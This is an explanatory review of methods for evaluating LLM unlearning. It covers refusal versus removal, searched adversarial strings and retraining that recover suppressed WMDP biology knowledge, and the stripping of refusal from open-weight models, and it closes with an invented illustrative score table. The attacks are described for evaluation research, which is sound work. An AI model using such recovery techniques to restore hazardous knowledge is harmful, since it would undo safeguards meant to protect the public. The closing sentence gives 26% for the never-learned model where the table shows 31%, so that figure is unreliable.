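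After RMU and ReVa, the model refused 61% of open questions but chose "I don't know" in only 7% of multiple-choice ones, so its refusals depend heavily on the form of the question. Gu and colleagues also treat RMU as having erased the knowledge, although later training on harmless text can restore most of it. When such a model says that it doesn't know, it may be correctly reporting what it can currently retrieve, even though its weights still contain the knowledge. Honest refusal is a worthwhile goal, but it therefore can't show that the knowledge has been removed.

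### Tests that may teach the answer

Recovering an answer is good evidence that the model had kept it only if the test did not supply it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests fail to rule this out. One such test uses a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that raises an unlearned model's score when it comes before each question. In an earlier study, a string of this kind raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Choosing among four options takes two bits of information, so Feng and colleagues compare

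answers: 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

where 32,000 is roughly the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The string could in principle hold enough information to give all those answers.

That is a statement about capacity, and the search used fewer than ten questions, so it could hardly have put the answers to the other 1,290 into the string. A more plausible worry is that a string or a few training examples could make a model follow a rule such as always choosing the longest option, without giving it any biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that this rule scores 46% on these questions. It can't fully explain the scores of 52.7% to 61.6% that Łucki and colleagues obtained after training on ten examples, but recovered knowledge may account for less of those scores than a comparison with the chance score of 25% suggests.

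Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the test answers, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a string. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Some of this gain may come from knowledge that the original model already had but did not normally show, so the experiment doesn't establish how much information the string added.

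Retraining has the same problem if the retain set helps a model guess the forget set. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors, and its accuracy also improved on held-out questions. Researchers can correct for this by giving the same retraining to a model that never knew the material and counting only the gain beyond that model's. Deeb and Roger ran a check of this kind, which is one reason their evidence of retained knowledge is convincing.

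The result can also depend on the task. With a search-based string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the test used its most probable letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Another way of scoring ignores the letters and compares the average log probability of each answer's text:

score of answer a = (1/|a|) log p(a | question)

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. After retraining, unlearned models often regained the original's accuracy when the test scored letters, but not when it scored the text, particularly after NPO. Feng and colleagues conclude that such tests cannot establish whether the information is present.

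If a model picks the right letters on a multiple-choice test well above chance, and controls have ruled out shortcuts and leaked answers, it must be using information in its weights, even if it can't write the answers. A free-text test shows how much of that information a user could get in ordinary sentences. This matters a great deal for a dangerous subject, but it is a separate question from whether the information has been removed.

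Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state how much information a test could give the model and report results across several formats. They also suggest memorisation tests, which check whether a short prompt makes the model reproduce a longer text. Reproducing the text is strong evidence that the model has it, but a model that doesn't reproduce it may still have it.

### What else a test battery needs

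One recovery method is rarely enough, since different unlearning methods fail in different ways. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports the highest accuracy that any of several recovery methods achieves. Taking the highest score inflates the result slightly by chance. If ten methods guessed independently on 1,273 questions, the best score would average about two points above the 25% expected from guessing. Counting a question as known if any method gets it right would be a serious mistake, because ten independent guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

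The same paper adds harmless questions close to the removed subject, which matter because a model can keep its MMLU score and still lose ordinary biology along with hazardous biology. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) estimates how sensitive the model's behaviour is to changes in its weights, and similarly compares the effects of unlearning on the forget set, related knowledge and general knowledge.

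A model may also be able to work out a removed fact from others it has kept. In a 2025 paper also called *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues tested for this by collecting related facts from the model and asking an AI judge whether the forgotten one follows from them. They found that standard tests overestimate unlearning. A correct answer that the model could have inferred doesn't show that it stored the fact itself, but the difference may not matter to a user.

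The natural baseline for all these tests is a model trained without the forget set. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), training one is infeasible for modern large models, so researchers use substitutes such as a small model or invented facts, though invented facts may be easier to remove than real ones.

### When refusal is enough

Researchers also disagree about whether reliable refusal counts as unlearning. *Position* (2026) argues that making a model refuse certain questions is not unlearning. A method that blocks disclosure can pass the usual tests even though the training data still influences the model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls for separate tests for undoing the effect of particular training examples and for removing a whole concept.

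*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats removal and suppression as different goals, each with its own uses and limits. Removing training data doesn't guarantee what a model will produce. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man and retrain from scratch, and the new model might still draw something that resembles him. If the harm comes from the output, suppression addresses it more directly.

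A company that runs a closed service may therefore have good reason to accept refusal, because it keeps the weights and can filter replies and watch for repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. The same argument applies to privacy if the concern is that the service will disclose someone's details. But a legal request for erasure may concern the data itself. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a request under European law might have nothing to do with suppressing outputs, and that how the law applies to trained models is still debated. Refusal can also create a privacy problem. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) show in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that a distinctive refusal can reveal what the developer removed.

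The case for relying on refusal is much weaker when users can download a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can fine-tune such models or remove the code that prevents harmful uses, and that the original developer can't monitor what they do. Since users can switch off refusal by fine-tuning the model or removing a direction in its activations, the knowledge itself has to be absent or very hard to restore.

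Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would not prevent every misuse, because the model may still explain a document that a user gives it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that ignorance might make a model worse at finding the right documents, as it does for people, but reports no direct test of this in large models. An AI agent may also have a memory outside its weights, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that clearing that memory, suppressing an answer and deleting a training record can have different outcomes. A developer needs to decide which of these outcomes matters before choosing a test.

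### Four invented models

The scores below are invented to show how the tests work together. The first three models are copies of one that scored 65% in forced choice. One copy has learned to refuse questions about the subject, one gives wrong answers because its knowledge has been suppressed, and one has become incoherent. The fourth model never learned the material. The forced-choice test has 1,000 four-option questions about the subject, and the retraining uses harmless, unrelated text. All figures are percentages.

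| Test | Refusing | Suppressed | Incoherent | Never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions refused | 96 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Open questions answered correctly | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Replies that make sense | 99 | 97 | 30 | 98 |
| Forced choice | 58 | 26 | 25 | 31 |
| Forced choice after retraining | 63 | 57 | 44 | 31 |
| General knowledge | 60 | 59 | 28 | 60 |
| General knowledge after retraining | 60 | 58 | 49 | 60 |

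Correct answers to open questions are rare in all four models, so a test that counted only those would pass them all. The refusal rate identifies the refusing model, but it would also flag an ignorant model that had learned to say "I don't know". A forced-choice test distinguishes the two, because the refusing model still chooses the right option 58% of the time.

The model that never learned the material scores 31% because it can rule out some implausible options. The suppressed model scores five points lower, at 26%, which is about what guessing would produce. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about two points, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap, and the suppressed model may be avoiding some right answers.

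The incoherent model stands out for giving few replies that make sense and for its poor general knowledge. After retraining on unrelated text, its general knowledge score rises by 21 points and its forced-choice score by 19, so much of its low forced-choice score came from general damage. The unrelated text could not have taught it the subject, so it must also have kept some knowledge of the subject.

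Only retraining clearly separates the suppressed model from the one that never learned the material. The suppressed model gains 31 points, while the other stays at 26%. If both had stayed at 26%, retraining would not have shown whether the suppressed model had unlearned the material.
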